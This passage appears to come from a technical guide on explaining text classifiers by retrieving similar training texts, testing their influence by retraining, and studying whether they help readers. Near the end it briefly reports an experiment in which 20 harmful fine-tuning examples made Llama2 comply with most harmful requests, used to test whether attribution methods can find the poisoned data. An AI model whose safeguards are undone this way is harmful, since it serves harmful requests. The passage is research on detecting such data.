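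Researchers found that much of the score in ordinary similarity models often came from matching identical words. Among biomedical sentence pairs that the models rated as very similar, the word pairs that contributed most for BERT included "tumor" with "tumor" and "leukemia" with "leukemia". A physician should therefore not assume that a retrieved case resembles the query beyond sharing words with it. In one version of BERT, the largest contribution came from the end-of-sentence markers, which mean nothing to a reader. Computing these contributions took about two minutes for a representation of 768 numbers on the researchers' hardware, which is practical for a few retrieved texts but too slow for a whole archive.

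Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, produce a similar table differently. They move in small steps from an empty reference input to the real text and average how sensitive the representation is across those steps. In one example, the table correctly links "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. With enough steps, the entries add up to the score to any desired accuracy, but the researchers must first alter and retrain the model. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, describe a later, approximate version that works on unaltered models.

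Highlighting only a few word pairs can be badly misleading. Möller and colleagues sorted the pairs by size and found that the top 5% added up to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. They needed at least 78% of all pairs to bring the deviation below 5 points. Two passages of 250 words have 62,500 word pairs, so even the top 5% would be more than 3,000, far too many to read. For long texts, adding up the entries by sentence or by type of word is probably better. Opitz and colleagues also expect that word-level explanations of long documents will need further summary.

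Matching the words' last-layer values takes much less computation. For each word in one text, the program finds the closest word in the other and adds up these best matches. Opitz and colleagues explain that a word's last-layer values already contain information from the words around it, so a line between two words doesn't show that those words produced the match. They conclude that no method gives the one true explanation of a similarity, and suggest treating the results of several methods as separate pieces of evidence. Several such pieces of evidence indicate that similarity models handle negation poorly, so an expert should check whether one note records a fever and its neighbour records none.

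*Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only repeated runs of the model. It copies short word sequences from the first sentence into every position of the second, replacing the words there, and records how much the similarity rises. If one replacement raises it from 0.6 to 1.0, the replaced words made the sentences different. This would suit counterfactuals, where a developer could also run the classifier after each swap to see which differences affect the class and not just the similarity.

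Changing several parts together can reveal more than ranking them one at a time. In an example from *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025), hiding two faces in a photograph and several words of its caption, including "restaurant", lowered the similarity between photograph and caption to below average. When a gradient-based ranking was used to choose what to hide, "restaurant" stayed visible and the similarity stayed near average.

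All these methods explain the similarity, so the warning about the shared n-gram applies to them too. One solution is to multiply the last-layer values by the final step's weights before computing the similarity, as in the weighted search for counterfactuals. This multiplication is another linear layer, so BiLRP can pass through it. The idea follows from the arithmetic but still needs testing on text classifiers.

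### A procedure for reading the texts

Highlights should come late in the reading, because someone who sees them first will tend to look only there. A workable order is:

1. Read the query text and the predicted class, and write down what a similar text ought to share with it.
2. Read the factuals and counterfactuals without highlights.
3. Name each shared feature precisely enough that someone else could count it. "Mentions the colour of clothing" will do, but "has a similar tone" won't.
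4. Check which of the retrieved texts have the feature.
5. Turn on the highlights and the classifier's weights, and see whether they support the proposed feature or suggest another.
6. Mark the feature as relevant, irrelevant or unclear.

The comparison in step 4 narrows down what a feature of the query text could explain:

| In the factuals? | In the counterfactuals? | What it may explain |
|---|---|---|
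| Yes | Yes | Why the texts are close, but not the choice of class |
| Yes | No | The predicted class |
| No | Yes | Why the other class was a plausible alternative |

For example, the shared genre of the three Latin letters belongs in the first row. The table is more useful with three or more texts of each kind, because with only one, a feature can easily be present or absent by chance.

A feature is relevant if the expert knows why it should bear on the class. An irrelevant feature, such as a letterhead that identifies the hospital in a classifier of diagnoses, may be a spurious association and should be reported to the developers. An unclear feature might be an overlooked similarity, so it should go through the further checks described below. If an expected similarity from the list in step 1 never turns up, the classifier may not be using it.

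### Neighbours that exposed misleading words

*Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (Rajani, Krause and colleagues, 2020) gives the most thorough example of such reading. Its classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa models, received two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and had to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The researchers took each pair's representation from the last layer, rescaled every dimension to the same mean and spread, and searched the training set for the nearest pairs by Euclidean distance.

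In one pair, the premise is that a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumped into the air, and the hypothesis is that his feet are not touching the ground. The right answer is entailment, but BERT predicted contradiction. The four nearest training pairs were all contradictions, and all mentioned colours, such as purple shorts or a black dog. The researchers suspected that BERT had learned to associate colour words with contradiction. They checked with LIME, which estimates each word's importance by varying the input and fitting a simple model to the resulting predictions. Colour words were among the most important for this prediction.

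That version of BERT was trained on only 1,666 pairs. Another version was trained on 8,330, made up of those pairs and others that crowdworkers had rewritten as little as possible to change the label. This second version classified the jumping man correctly, and LIME no longer gave weight to the colours.

The added pairs caused a new problem. The first version had correctly predicted neutral for a hypothesis about two men, one dressed up for a night out and the other not, but the second predicted contradiction. All four of the second version's nearest neighbours had "not" in the hypothesis. Three were labelled contradiction, and the fourth was a clear contradiction mislabelled as entailment. LIME again confirmed the suspicion that the model was relying on "not" by ranking it as the most important word.

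Rajani and colleagues then looked beyond the single example and found that the word "not" occurred in about 37% of the original training examples and 60% of the larger set. BERT's accuracy on entailment pairs containing a negation was 10% lower after training on the larger set. This drop is stronger evidence than the percentages, which don't show how often "not" occurred in each class. For colours, the researchers relied on the neighbours and LIME, without a similar count.

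They also tested whether neighbours could reveal wrong labels. They deliberately mislabelled 10% of the 1,666 training pairs, trained BERT on them and retrieved the nearest training pair for each validation pair. They flagged the training pair as a possible mistake if its label differed from BERT's prediction for the validation pair. Averaged over three runs, the precision was 0.84 and the recall 0.73, which means the method flagged roughly 145 pairs, about 122 of which were among the 167 mislabelled ones. Ranking pairs by training loss, the usual alternative, required checking about 65% of the training set to find as many mislabelled pairs.

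Random labelling mistakes are probably easier to find than real ones, because people tend to mislabel ambiguous texts. The test also used thousands of validation pairs as queries, whereas an expert reads only a few predictions. Still, an expert who thinks a neighbour has the wrong label should report it, because the mistake may affect other predictions too.

The removal test was meant to show that BERT depends on the retrieved examples. The researchers counted how often each training pair was among the 16 nearest neighbours of the others, removed the 10% with the highest counts and trained BERT again. Accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed random pairs. When they raised the share to 30%, accuracy fell by another 6%, compared with 4% for random pairs.

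The test by Rajani and colleagues shows that pairs which are often neighbours matter for overall accuracy. It doesn't establish their conclusion that a prediction is closely tied to its neighbours. To learn whether a particular prediction depended on its neighbours, they would have had to remove those neighbours and see whether that prediction changed.

A reader who suspects a word can also check which words are nearest to it in the model. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative. The words nearest to "movie" in RoBERTa included "film" and "music" before training on these reviews, and "disappointing" and "flawed" afterwards.

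The researchers measured the change with a second classifier trained on unfiltered reviews. They gave it the 100 nearest words from before and after training and averaged the differences in predicted probability. The average was 67.4 percentage points for "movie" but 0.03 for "film", which they had left alone. With unfiltered training data, the figure for "movie" was 0.09. The researchers knew which word to look at and had unbiased data for the second classifier. An expert checking a real archive usually has neither, but can still compare the two lists of neighbours by eye in a few minutes.

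### Telling a discovery from a coincidence

A similarity between a few texts can easily be due to chance. All four neighbours of the jumping man example mentioned colours. If 60% of the training pairs mention colours, four random pairs would all do so about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), but if only 30% do, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Anyone who notices a shared feature should therefore check how common it is in the rest of the training set. This calculation still understates the probability of a coincidence, because a reader who looks for any shared feature has many chances to find one.

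A better safeguard is to mix the retrieved texts with random ones. For each query, someone else puts the factual together with four random texts of the same class and hides which is which. The expert picks the text closest to the query and lists what each of the five shares with it. An expert who guesses has a one in five chance of picking the factual each time, and over ten queries has a 12% chance of getting four or more right and a 0.6% chance of getting six or more. If the expert lists equally convincing similarities for the random texts, those found in the retrieved text mean little. The same test works for counterfactuals, with random texts from the counterfactual's class.

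The random texts should match the retrieved one in genre, topic, period and length. Otherwise an expert could pick out Boccaccio's letter just because the other four passages come from commentaries on Dante. If the expert does well with unmatched texts but no better than chance with matched ones, the expert probably recognised only genre or topic. The classifier's similarity may still be meaningful, since an authorship classifier may rely on small differences in frequency that no reader would notice.

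A similarity that survives should then be checked on texts that nobody has used so far. Suppose a philologist notices that an author's retrieved letters share a closing formula. In new letters, the formula occurs in 30 of 100 by that author and in 12 of 100 by others. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{100}+\frac{0.12\times0.88}{100}}\approx 0.056$$

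or 5.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Someone who tests twenty ideas like this should still expect one to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, and needs a stricter one, such as 0.25%. The new texts should also come from different works, since passages from one work tend to share many features.

Checking new texts can show whether the formula is a real habit of the author, but finding out whether the classifier uses it requires deleting it from some texts and running the classifier again. The classifier might ignore the formula even if the habit is real. The reverse seems to be true of colour words, which BERT relied on although they have no general connection with contradiction. A scholar looking for something new about the author needs the check on new texts, while a developer looking for faults in the classifier needs the deletion test.

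### What historians have learned from retrieved material

There seems to be no published case of an expert learning something new about texts from a classifier's factuals and counterfactuals. The best-documented similar case concerns tables of numbers. In *Historical insights at scale*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2024) studied 359 editions of astronomy textbooks printed between 1472 and 1650. Almost 10,000 of the 76,000 pages contain numerical tables, which makes nearly 48 million pairs of pages, far more than historians could compare.

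Few experts can judge how similar such tables are, so the researchers had little labelled data. They trained a network only to recognise single digits, then counted the pairs of neighbouring digits on each page. The program used the resulting 100 counts per page to group similar pages.

The groups helped the historians find a change in how textbooks divided the Earth. Since antiquity, scholars had divided the habitable part of the world into seven climate zones, defined by the length of the longest day. After the voyages of exploration, some textbooks included tables with 24 zones, reaching from the equator to the polar circle. Among the similar pages, the historians identified a third version with nine zones. It extended the old scheme just far enough north to include Wittenberg, where the Protestant Reformation had begun.

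They also found that the 24-zone table had spread mainly through editions that also printed the old seven-zone table. The authority of the old scheme had apparently helped the new one to spread, whereas historians had mostly regarded the climate zones as a fixed inheritance from antiquity. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, put the number of relevant pages at 225 and stressed that historians must validate what the program finds.

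To check the similarity measure, Eberle and colleagues applied BiLRP to two tables with the same content in their 2020 paper. Their purpose-built network matched the digits, while a general image network partly matched the borders of the tables. They argued that this one pair was enough to show which network was better, but a single pair can only expose a fault, not show how common it is. A later comparison is more convincing because it used a set of pages that the researchers had identified by hand as the same table. Grouping by pairs of digits reached 90% purity (the share of pages grouped with their own kind), compared with 64% for the general network.

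They also compared changes in the variety of printed tables with what random representations would give. Variety dropped between 1540 and 1560, but the drop disappeared when they left out one group of tables from the editions of the French royal mathematician Oronce Finé. The comparison with random representations is a useful control for trends across the collection, but it doesn't test whether an individual match is due to chance.

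The nine-zone tables are a convincing discovery because any historian can check them in the books without trusting the similarity score. It is harder to say how often such groups lead to anything new, since the team chose its case studies using both the groups and its own knowledge of the period.

Aeneas searches more than 176,000 Latin inscriptions for ones that resemble a given inscription in wording, date or place, according to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025). In a study, 23 historians worked on inscriptions alone before seeing the retrieved parallels, so they had already formed their own view. One wrote that the parallels had "completely changed my perception of the inscription" and contained details decisive for restoring and dating it. Google DeepMind, which helped build the system, quotes the comment without naming the historian or the inscription,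 so other scholars can't check what the historian learned.

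## Testing whether the retrieved texts reflect the classifier

An expert can find a retrieved text informative even if it had no effect on the prediction. Someone who shows a training text next to a prediction may be claiming that the classifier represents that text and the input similarly, or that the training text helped cause the prediction. The search supports only the claim about representation, and only if it compares the classifier's own representations of the texts. Many readers will still assume the causal claim, especially if the screen introduces the texts with the word "because".

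The model randomisation test described earlier checks whether a ranking depends on the trained classifier at all. The causal claim instead requires evidence of what the classifier would have predicted if it had been trained on different data.

### Influence and its approximation

Deleting a training text and retraining gives its influence. Let *L*(*q*, θ) be the loss on the query text *q*, with the predicted class as its label. If θ̂ stands for the parameters after training on everything and θ̂₋z for the parameters after training without the text *z*, then

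$$I(z,q)=L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)$$

A positive value means *z* supported the prediction. For example, if deleting *z* lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.90 to 0.85, the usual loss, −log *p*, rises from 0.105 to 0.163, so the influence is about 0.057.

The Latin training set has more than 2,400 passages, so this would take more than 2,400 retrainings. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from robust statistics that needs only the one trained model. They calculate how the best parameters would shift if *z* counted slightly more in training, and treat deletion as lowering its weight by 1/*n*:

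$$I(z,q)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here *n* is the number of training texts, and the two ∇*L* terms are the gradients of the loss on the query and on the training text. *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, so its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the loss rises slowly. The sign convention varies between papers. Koh and Liang's score is negative for a helpful text because it measures how adding weight to that text changes the loss on the query, while *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses positive scores for helpful texts, as here.

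A model with one parameter shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose it predicts the average of the training numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4, and its loss is half the squared error. The second derivative of the loss is then 1 and the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the estimated shift in the average from deleting 10 is −6/5 = −1.2. The true average without 10 is 2.5, a shift of −1.5, so the estimate is off by 20%. With 1,000 numbers, it would be off by 0.1%.

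The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that the loss is strictly convex, or bowl-shaped. Koh and Liang retrained a logistic regression model on handwritten digits, leaving out one image each time. The actual changes closely matched the estimates, but a fine-tuned RoBERTa satisfies neither assumption.

### Why a near neighbour may have little influence

For two-class logistic regression, the approximation becomes

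$$I(z,q)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,y_q\,y_z\,(1-p_q)(1-p_z)\;x_q^{\top}H^{-1}x_z$$

where the labels *y* are 1 or −1, the *x* are the input lists, and *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the label. The factor 1 − *p*_z is tiny for a training text that the classifier has learned well. If *p*_z is 0.99 for one text and 0.40 for another, the second has 60 times the influence, other things being equal. A near copy of the query can therefore matter less than a distant text that the classifier finds difficult.

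A training text also has less influence when the training set contains others like it. If the set contains 40 almost identical spam messages, deleting one leaves 39 with the same effect on training. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant texts make attribution methods for language models perform worse.

A training example can even have a negative influence on a test example of the same class. When Koh and Liang trained a model to separate 1s from 7s, some of the training 7s made the model less confident that a particular test image was a 7. The dot product of the pixel values cannot show this, because pixel values are never negative and so every training image with the test image's label seems helpful. The dot product of TF-IDF vectors has the same limitation, because TF-IDF weights are never negative either.

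In the Latin SVM, Boccaccio's letter could be the training passage nearest to Pier's and still have no influence at all on the classifier. A standard SVM has zero loss on any of Dante's training passages that scores above 1, and on any other that scores below −1. Retraining without such a passage wouldn't change the classifier, as long as the n-grams and their TF-IDF weights stay fixed. Anyone with the trained SVM could check whether the letter is one of these passages by looking up its score.

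### Removing the neighbours and retraining

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, compared similarity methods with influence methods on text classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT on 6,920 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative (SST), and on 10,000 premise–hypothesis pairs like those in Rajani and colleagues' study (MNLI). Accuracy was 90.6% on SST and 71.2% on MNLI. Their similarity methods compared the values in the classifier's penultimate layer. They note that there is "no guarantee that similarity reflects 'influence' at all".

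Each method ranked 500 training texts for each of 100 test texts. The similarity rankings agreed only modestly with the gradient rankings, which agreed much better with each other. Leaving out *H* hardly changed the order.

They then took 50 test texts from each dataset, removed the 50 or 500 top-ranked training texts for each one, and retrained BERT. The table shows the average change in the probability of the class that BERT originally predicted.

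| Texts removed | SST, 50 | SST, 500 | MNLI, 50 | MNLI, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Nearest by Euclidean distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Nearest by cosine similarity | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Influence functions | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Dot product of gradients | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |

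Removing the 500 sentiment examples nearest to a query lowered the probability by 0.540, about as much as removing the 500 chosen by influence functions (0.526) and far more than removing random examples (0.021). These nearest examples therefore matter as a group. On MNLI, removing the nearest examples had a larger effect than removing those chosen by influence functions when 50 were removed, but a smaller effect when 500 were.

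Removing only the 50 nearest sentiment examples by Euclidean distance did no better than random removal, and an expert is likely to read only about five. The other differences at 50 texts are hard to interpret because the random results had a standard deviation of about 0.02.

Random removal is also a rather weak baseline. The 500 nearest texts probably almost all belonged to the predicted class, while random texts would come from both classes. If the classes were equal in size, removing 500 texts from one would reduce that class to 46% of the training set. That shift alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 0.540, but removing 500 random texts from the predicted class would have been a fairer comparison.

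Pezeshkpour and colleagues also checked whether the methods could expose a known fault. Models trained on MNLI tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share most of their words, as in "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". HANS is a dataset built around such faults. The researchers took HANS pairs that the model had wrongly classified as entailment and, for each one, measured the word overlap within the training pair that each method ranked first.

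| Method | Average word overlap |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, BERT's own values | 0.56 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.55 |
| Influence functions | 0.43 |
| Random choice | 0.40 |
| Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, sentence-BERT | 0.38 to 0.39 |

Sentence-BERT is a general model for comparing sentences, and the researchers had not fine-tuned it on the task. Its failure here is a good reason to search with the classifier's own values, because a general measure of similarity missed the feature behind the errors. The 0.56 for the neighbours supports the claim about representation more than the causal claim. To show that the overlapping pairs caused the mistakes, the researchers would have had to remove those pairs and see whether the mistakes went away.

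Influence functions also did poorly at simple retrieval. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues replaced one random word in each SST training text and searched with the altered version, Euclidean distance ranked the original first 99.9% of the time and influence functions 0.01% of the time. Influence functions failed because, again, they rank a few texts with large gradients first for any query.

Similarity search is also much faster than computing influence functions over BERT's top five layers. On a 2015 graphics card, the influence functions took about five minutes per test text, or six days for the whole SST test set, compared with 0.2 seconds for similarity. Restricting them to the final linear layer cut the time to less than a hundredth of a second per text, so speed is a reason to avoid only the five-layer version.

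### From averages to a single text

These averages don't establish that any one displayed text affected a prediction. An average drop of 0.54 could mean that about half of the predictions collapsed while the rest barely changed. The effect of 500 texts can't be divided among them either, because each may be replaceable by the others. Rajani and colleagues removed frequently retrieved pairs, but their test also doesn't establish that any one pair affected a prediction.

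Measuring the effect of one text is difficult because two training runs on identical data give different probabilities. The runs may start from different random parameters, and they process the texts in a different order. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) compares this noise with the effect of deleting single examples. The study used two small image datasets, with 150 and 500 training images, and tested whether the effect differed reliably from zero for each pair of training and test images.

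With different starting parameters, the average p-value was 0.33 on the easier dataset and 0.69 on the harder one, so for many pairs the effect could not be distinguished from noise. The model most similar to a fine-tuned RoBERTa was a vision transformer in which the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. Its average p-values were 0.79 and 0.78, even though every run started from the same parameters. A few pairs had stable effects, and the researchers recommend trusting attributions only for those.

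Gradient cosine was much more stable across training runs than the true effect of deleting a training example (an average p-value of 0.003, against 0.33, on the easier dataset). Retrieving the same neighbours in every run is therefore not evidence that they influenced the classifier.

Averaging out the noise takes a lot of computation. To measure the effects of 50 training examples on GPT2-small, a language model of about BERT's size, *LoRIF* (2026) trained one model on the full training set and 50 on reduced sets for each of 50 random seeds, or 2,550 runs in all. Smaller checks are common. For example, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) confirms its faster test by full retraining for only four test samples, removing 20 to 100 training texts at a time.

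### The soundness objection

Dodge (2022), in *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, argues that a classifier should be explained by cases only if it decides by cases, as a *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier does. An explanation is sound if it contains only true statements about how the system works. An SVM or a neural network doesn't consult the training texts when it classifies, so deleting them after training would not change its predictions. Presenting the retrieved texts as the reasons for its decision is therefore unsound, because it describes a different kind of classifier.

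Unsound explanations sometimes contradict the decision. In an earlier study, Dodge and colleagues explained predictions about reoffending by giving the share of people with identical features who had reoffended. In 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of those people had the predicted outcome. The retrieval method would never reveal such a conflict, because it always shows texts from both classes, even when nine of the ten nearest belong to the class the classifier rejected. A simple remedy would be to show how many of the nearest texts belong to each class.

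Dodge also objects that distance means little unless we know where the class boundary is, since moving the same distance may change the prediction in one place and not in another. But for a linear classifier, every text closer to the query than the boundary must get the same class as the query, and the distance to the boundary is |*h*(*x*)|/‖*w*‖, as given earlier. The same holds for distances in a network's last layer if its final step is linear. Closeness therefore constrains the prediction, although it doesn't identify which training texts produced the boundary. Dodge is right to object to reading a retrieved text as a cause of the prediction, but the objection is much weaker against a program that is presented only as finding similar texts.

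One reply is to change the classifier so that the objection no longer applies. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2024) developed their earlier idea of passing a network's representations to a simpler classifier that makes the final decision. The table shows the original networks' accuracy on toxic speech (ToxiGen) and entailment (e-SNLI), and the change in percentage points when a vote among the nearest neighbours made the decision instead.

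| Network | ToxiGen, original | Change | e-SNLI, original | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 80.85% | +0.74 | 90.28% | +0.11 |
| DeBERTa-large | 82.77% | +0.96 | 91.75% | −0.77 |
| Flan-T5-large | 81.38% | 0.00 | 90.85% | −0.62 |

The losses in accuracy are small. The largest, 2.82 points, came from a method that assigns each text the label of the nearest cluster centre. But the kinds of errors also changed. With DeBERTa, the share of toxic texts that the system caught fell by 5.63 points, which would matter to a moderator. Decision trees lost 11.87 points on the same measure.

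Su and colleagues stress that the neighbours explain the new classifier and not the original network, whose predictions may differ. The explanation is also less faithful if it shows only some of the neighbours that voted. If all five neighbours vote for the predicted class, the counterfactual (the nearest text of another class) played no part in the decision.

Even when the nearest neighbours determine the prediction, removing one of them rarely changes it. Su and colleagues searched for sets of training texts whose removal would change a nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction. They always found such a set, with a median size of 211 texts on ToxiGen and 77.5 on e-SNLI. When one neighbour is removed, the next-nearest text replaces it and usually has the same label. The removals affected only the vote, since the network that produced the representations had already been trained on the deleted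 texts.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, build something similar into language models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. Their model, PRISM, forms the scores ℓ for the next word from a few learned vectors called prototypes:

$$\ell=Wr+\sum_i a_i\,Wp_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is a prototype, *a*ᵢ is how strongly the current text activates it, *W* turns vectors into word scores, and *r* is what the prototypes don't capture. Training pulls each prototype towards a cluster of similar training contexts. Average accuracy was either within 2.5 percentage points of that of comparable standard models or higher. The prototypes contribute to the prediction, but each is the centre of a cluster and not a real text, so the displayed contexts only illustrate it.

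The other reply is to claim only that the retrieved training data is similar. Guide Labs, the company behind the language model Steerling-8B, does this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The similarity is supposed to be meaningful because the search uses the model's own encoder.

The system as built doesn't quite meet that condition. Another model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, produced the vectors for the roughly 11 billion passages in the index. A small network with about 15 million parameters translates Steerling's internal vector for an output into that model's space, where the search takes place. Searching for a passage already in the index returns it among the top ten results 96.8% of the time, but this tests the compression of the vectors, not whether Steerling treats the passages alike. A classifier with even a few million training texts doesn't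 need this compromise, because it is practical to run all of them through the classifier itself.

### Classifiers built on large language models

A developer can turn a large language model into a classifier by fine-tuning it on labelled texts. The developer can also prompt the model, describing the classes in an instruction, perhaps with a few labelled examples, without changing its parameters. The choice determines which texts are available to search.

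| Kind of classifier | Texts that may have shaped the prediction | Texts the developer can usually search |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | The provider's training data and the labelled texts | The labelled texts |
| Prompted with examples | The provider's training data and the examples | The examples |
| Prompted without examples | The provider's training data | None |

Few developers have access to the provider's training data. They can still search a separate labelled archive for texts that the model represents similarly to the query, but unless the provider trained on that archive, those texts can't have influenced the model's prediction. If the model is available only through an online service that doesn't return its internal values, the search has to use another encoder, and the sentence-BERT result above suggests that the retrieved texts may then not reflect the classifier.

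A causal test is easy only for examples in a prompt, because deleting one and rerunning the model takes seconds. With eight examples, one run with all of them and eight runs that each leave one out show what each example contributes on its own. Repeating the test with the examples in several orders is worthwhile because their order can also affect the answer.

For fine-tuned models, researchers have worked mainly on making influence functions fast enough. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scaled them from models with 300 million parameters to models with up to 52 billion. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the right texts. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b on several tasks, one of which used 1,000 texts labelled with one of five emotions. On Llama2,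 the training text whose hidden values were most similar to the query's had the right emotion for 88.5% of queries, compared with 27% to 33% for the text ranked first by each of three versions of influence functions.

This comparison assumes that texts of the same class are the influential ones, so it repeats the identical class test and does not measure the effect of removing texts. Another of their experiments is more informative because the cause is known. Llama2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, but with 90.48% after the researchers mixed in 20 harmful ones, so the harmful examples, as a group, caused the change. With about 230 harmless examples in the mix, similarity ranked a harmful one first 97.7% of the time, and influence functions did so at most 7.3% of the time. Similarity was much worse at finding all 20 harmful examples. On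 average, only about half of them were among the 20 nearest, and with Mistral only 16%.

Methods also disagree about which texts matter. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. The methods fell into families based on gradients, the model's internal values, outside encoders or shared words. Agreement between families was low and varied by task, but was consistent across models. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that each family captures a different notion of influence. They did not retrain any models without the selected texts, so the study can't show which family most accurately identifies influential texts. *DATE-LM* (2025), an attribution benchmark, also finds that the best method depends on the task, and that simple similarity sometimes beats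 gradient methods that need more compute.

Gradients from language models can also depend more on the format of the answer than on the task. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. Gradients from benchmarks with the same answer format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise. When they rewrote a benchmark to require a different kind of answer, the cosine similarity between its new and original gradients was near zero. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a mixture of classification examples and general instructions, a gradient search may therefore return texts that merely require the same kind of answer. Searching only the classification examples, all in one format, should reduce the problem.

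Current methods can produce a useful shortlist of training texts, particularly when a distinctive group of texts caused the behaviour, but they can't reliably attribute a prediction to a single ordinary text.

### A short test routine

A practitioner who can retrain the classifier can check both claims as follows. Without retraining, only the first two steps are possible.

1. Check that the vectors for the query and the training texts come from the same trained version of the classifier, then run the model randomisation test.
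2. For 200 new texts, find the ten nearest training texts of any class. Count how often their majority agrees with the classifier's prediction, and flag the queries where it doesn't.
3. Choose 50 queries at random. For each, remove the nearest 1% of the training texts from the predicted class and retrain. Do the same after removing equally many random texts from that class, and use the same three random seeds for both versions and for the full training set.
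4. Compare the two drops in probability for every query, and look at the spread as well as the average. Probabilities near 1 can hardly move, so the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are a better scale for confident predictions.
5. To make a causal claim about one text, retrain with and without it in pairs of runs that share a seed.

Step 3 takes 303 training runs, which are quick for a linear SVM but take about a day for a network that trains in five minutes. In a small class, 1% may be a single text, so it makes sense to try 5% and 10% as well.

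For step 5, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect δ at the usual 5% level is roughly

$$m\approx\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs. If *s* is 0.03 and the text changes the probability by 0.01, this comes to 71 pairs, or 142 training runs for one text. For most displayed texts that is not worth the trouble, and the program should simply label them "texts that the classifier represents similarly". If the neighbours have a clearly larger effect than the random texts in step 4, it can add that removing groups of such texts tends to weaken predictions like this one.

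## Testing whether retrieved examples help people

A retrieved text can reflect the classifier well and still not help the expert who reads it. Only an experiment with readers can show whether it helps, and nobody ran one on the Latin letters. Researchers have tested similar explanations elsewhere, mostly with lay people. Their results partly conflict, largely because the studies used different tasks and examples and measured different outcomes.

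### What a study can measure

| Outcome | What the researchers record |
|---|---|
| Error detection | Whether people notice that a prediction is wrong |
| Joint accuracy | How often people's final decisions are right when they have the classifier's help |
| Predicting the classifier | Whether people can tell what the classifier will output for a text |
| Learning | Whether people find out something new and true about the texts |
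| Trust | How people rate the classifier, or how often they follow it |

Higher trust is not a benefit in itself, because people may follow wrong predictions as readily as right ones. It can even raise joint accuracy without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose a classifier is right with probability *a*, and people follow a share *f*ᴿ of its right predictions and a share *f*ᵂ of its wrong ones. With two classes, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gets the right answer, so

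$$\text{joint accuracy}=a\,f_R+(1-a)(1-f_W)$$

If *a* is 0.87 and both shares rise by 10 percentage points, people gain 8.7 points of accuracy on the right predictions and lose 1.3 on the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises by 7.4 points, although they are no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. If half of the predictions were wrong, the same change would leave their accuracy unchanged. The difference *f*ᴿ − *f*ᵂ is a better measure of judgement because it stays the same when people simply become more trusting or more suspicious.

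### Handwritten digits

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* reports a study of 98 English speakers recruited online. They judged a neural network's classifications of 36 images of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. Half of the classifications were wrong. Each came with three training images. One group saw the nearest neighbours, and the other saw class-typical neighbours.

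| | Nearest neighbours | Class-typical neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of wrong predictions (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rated correctness of right predictions (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of predictions judged correctly | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Seconds per image | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The people who saw typical images were better and faster at spotting errors. They did not trust the system more or find the examples more helpful, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement.

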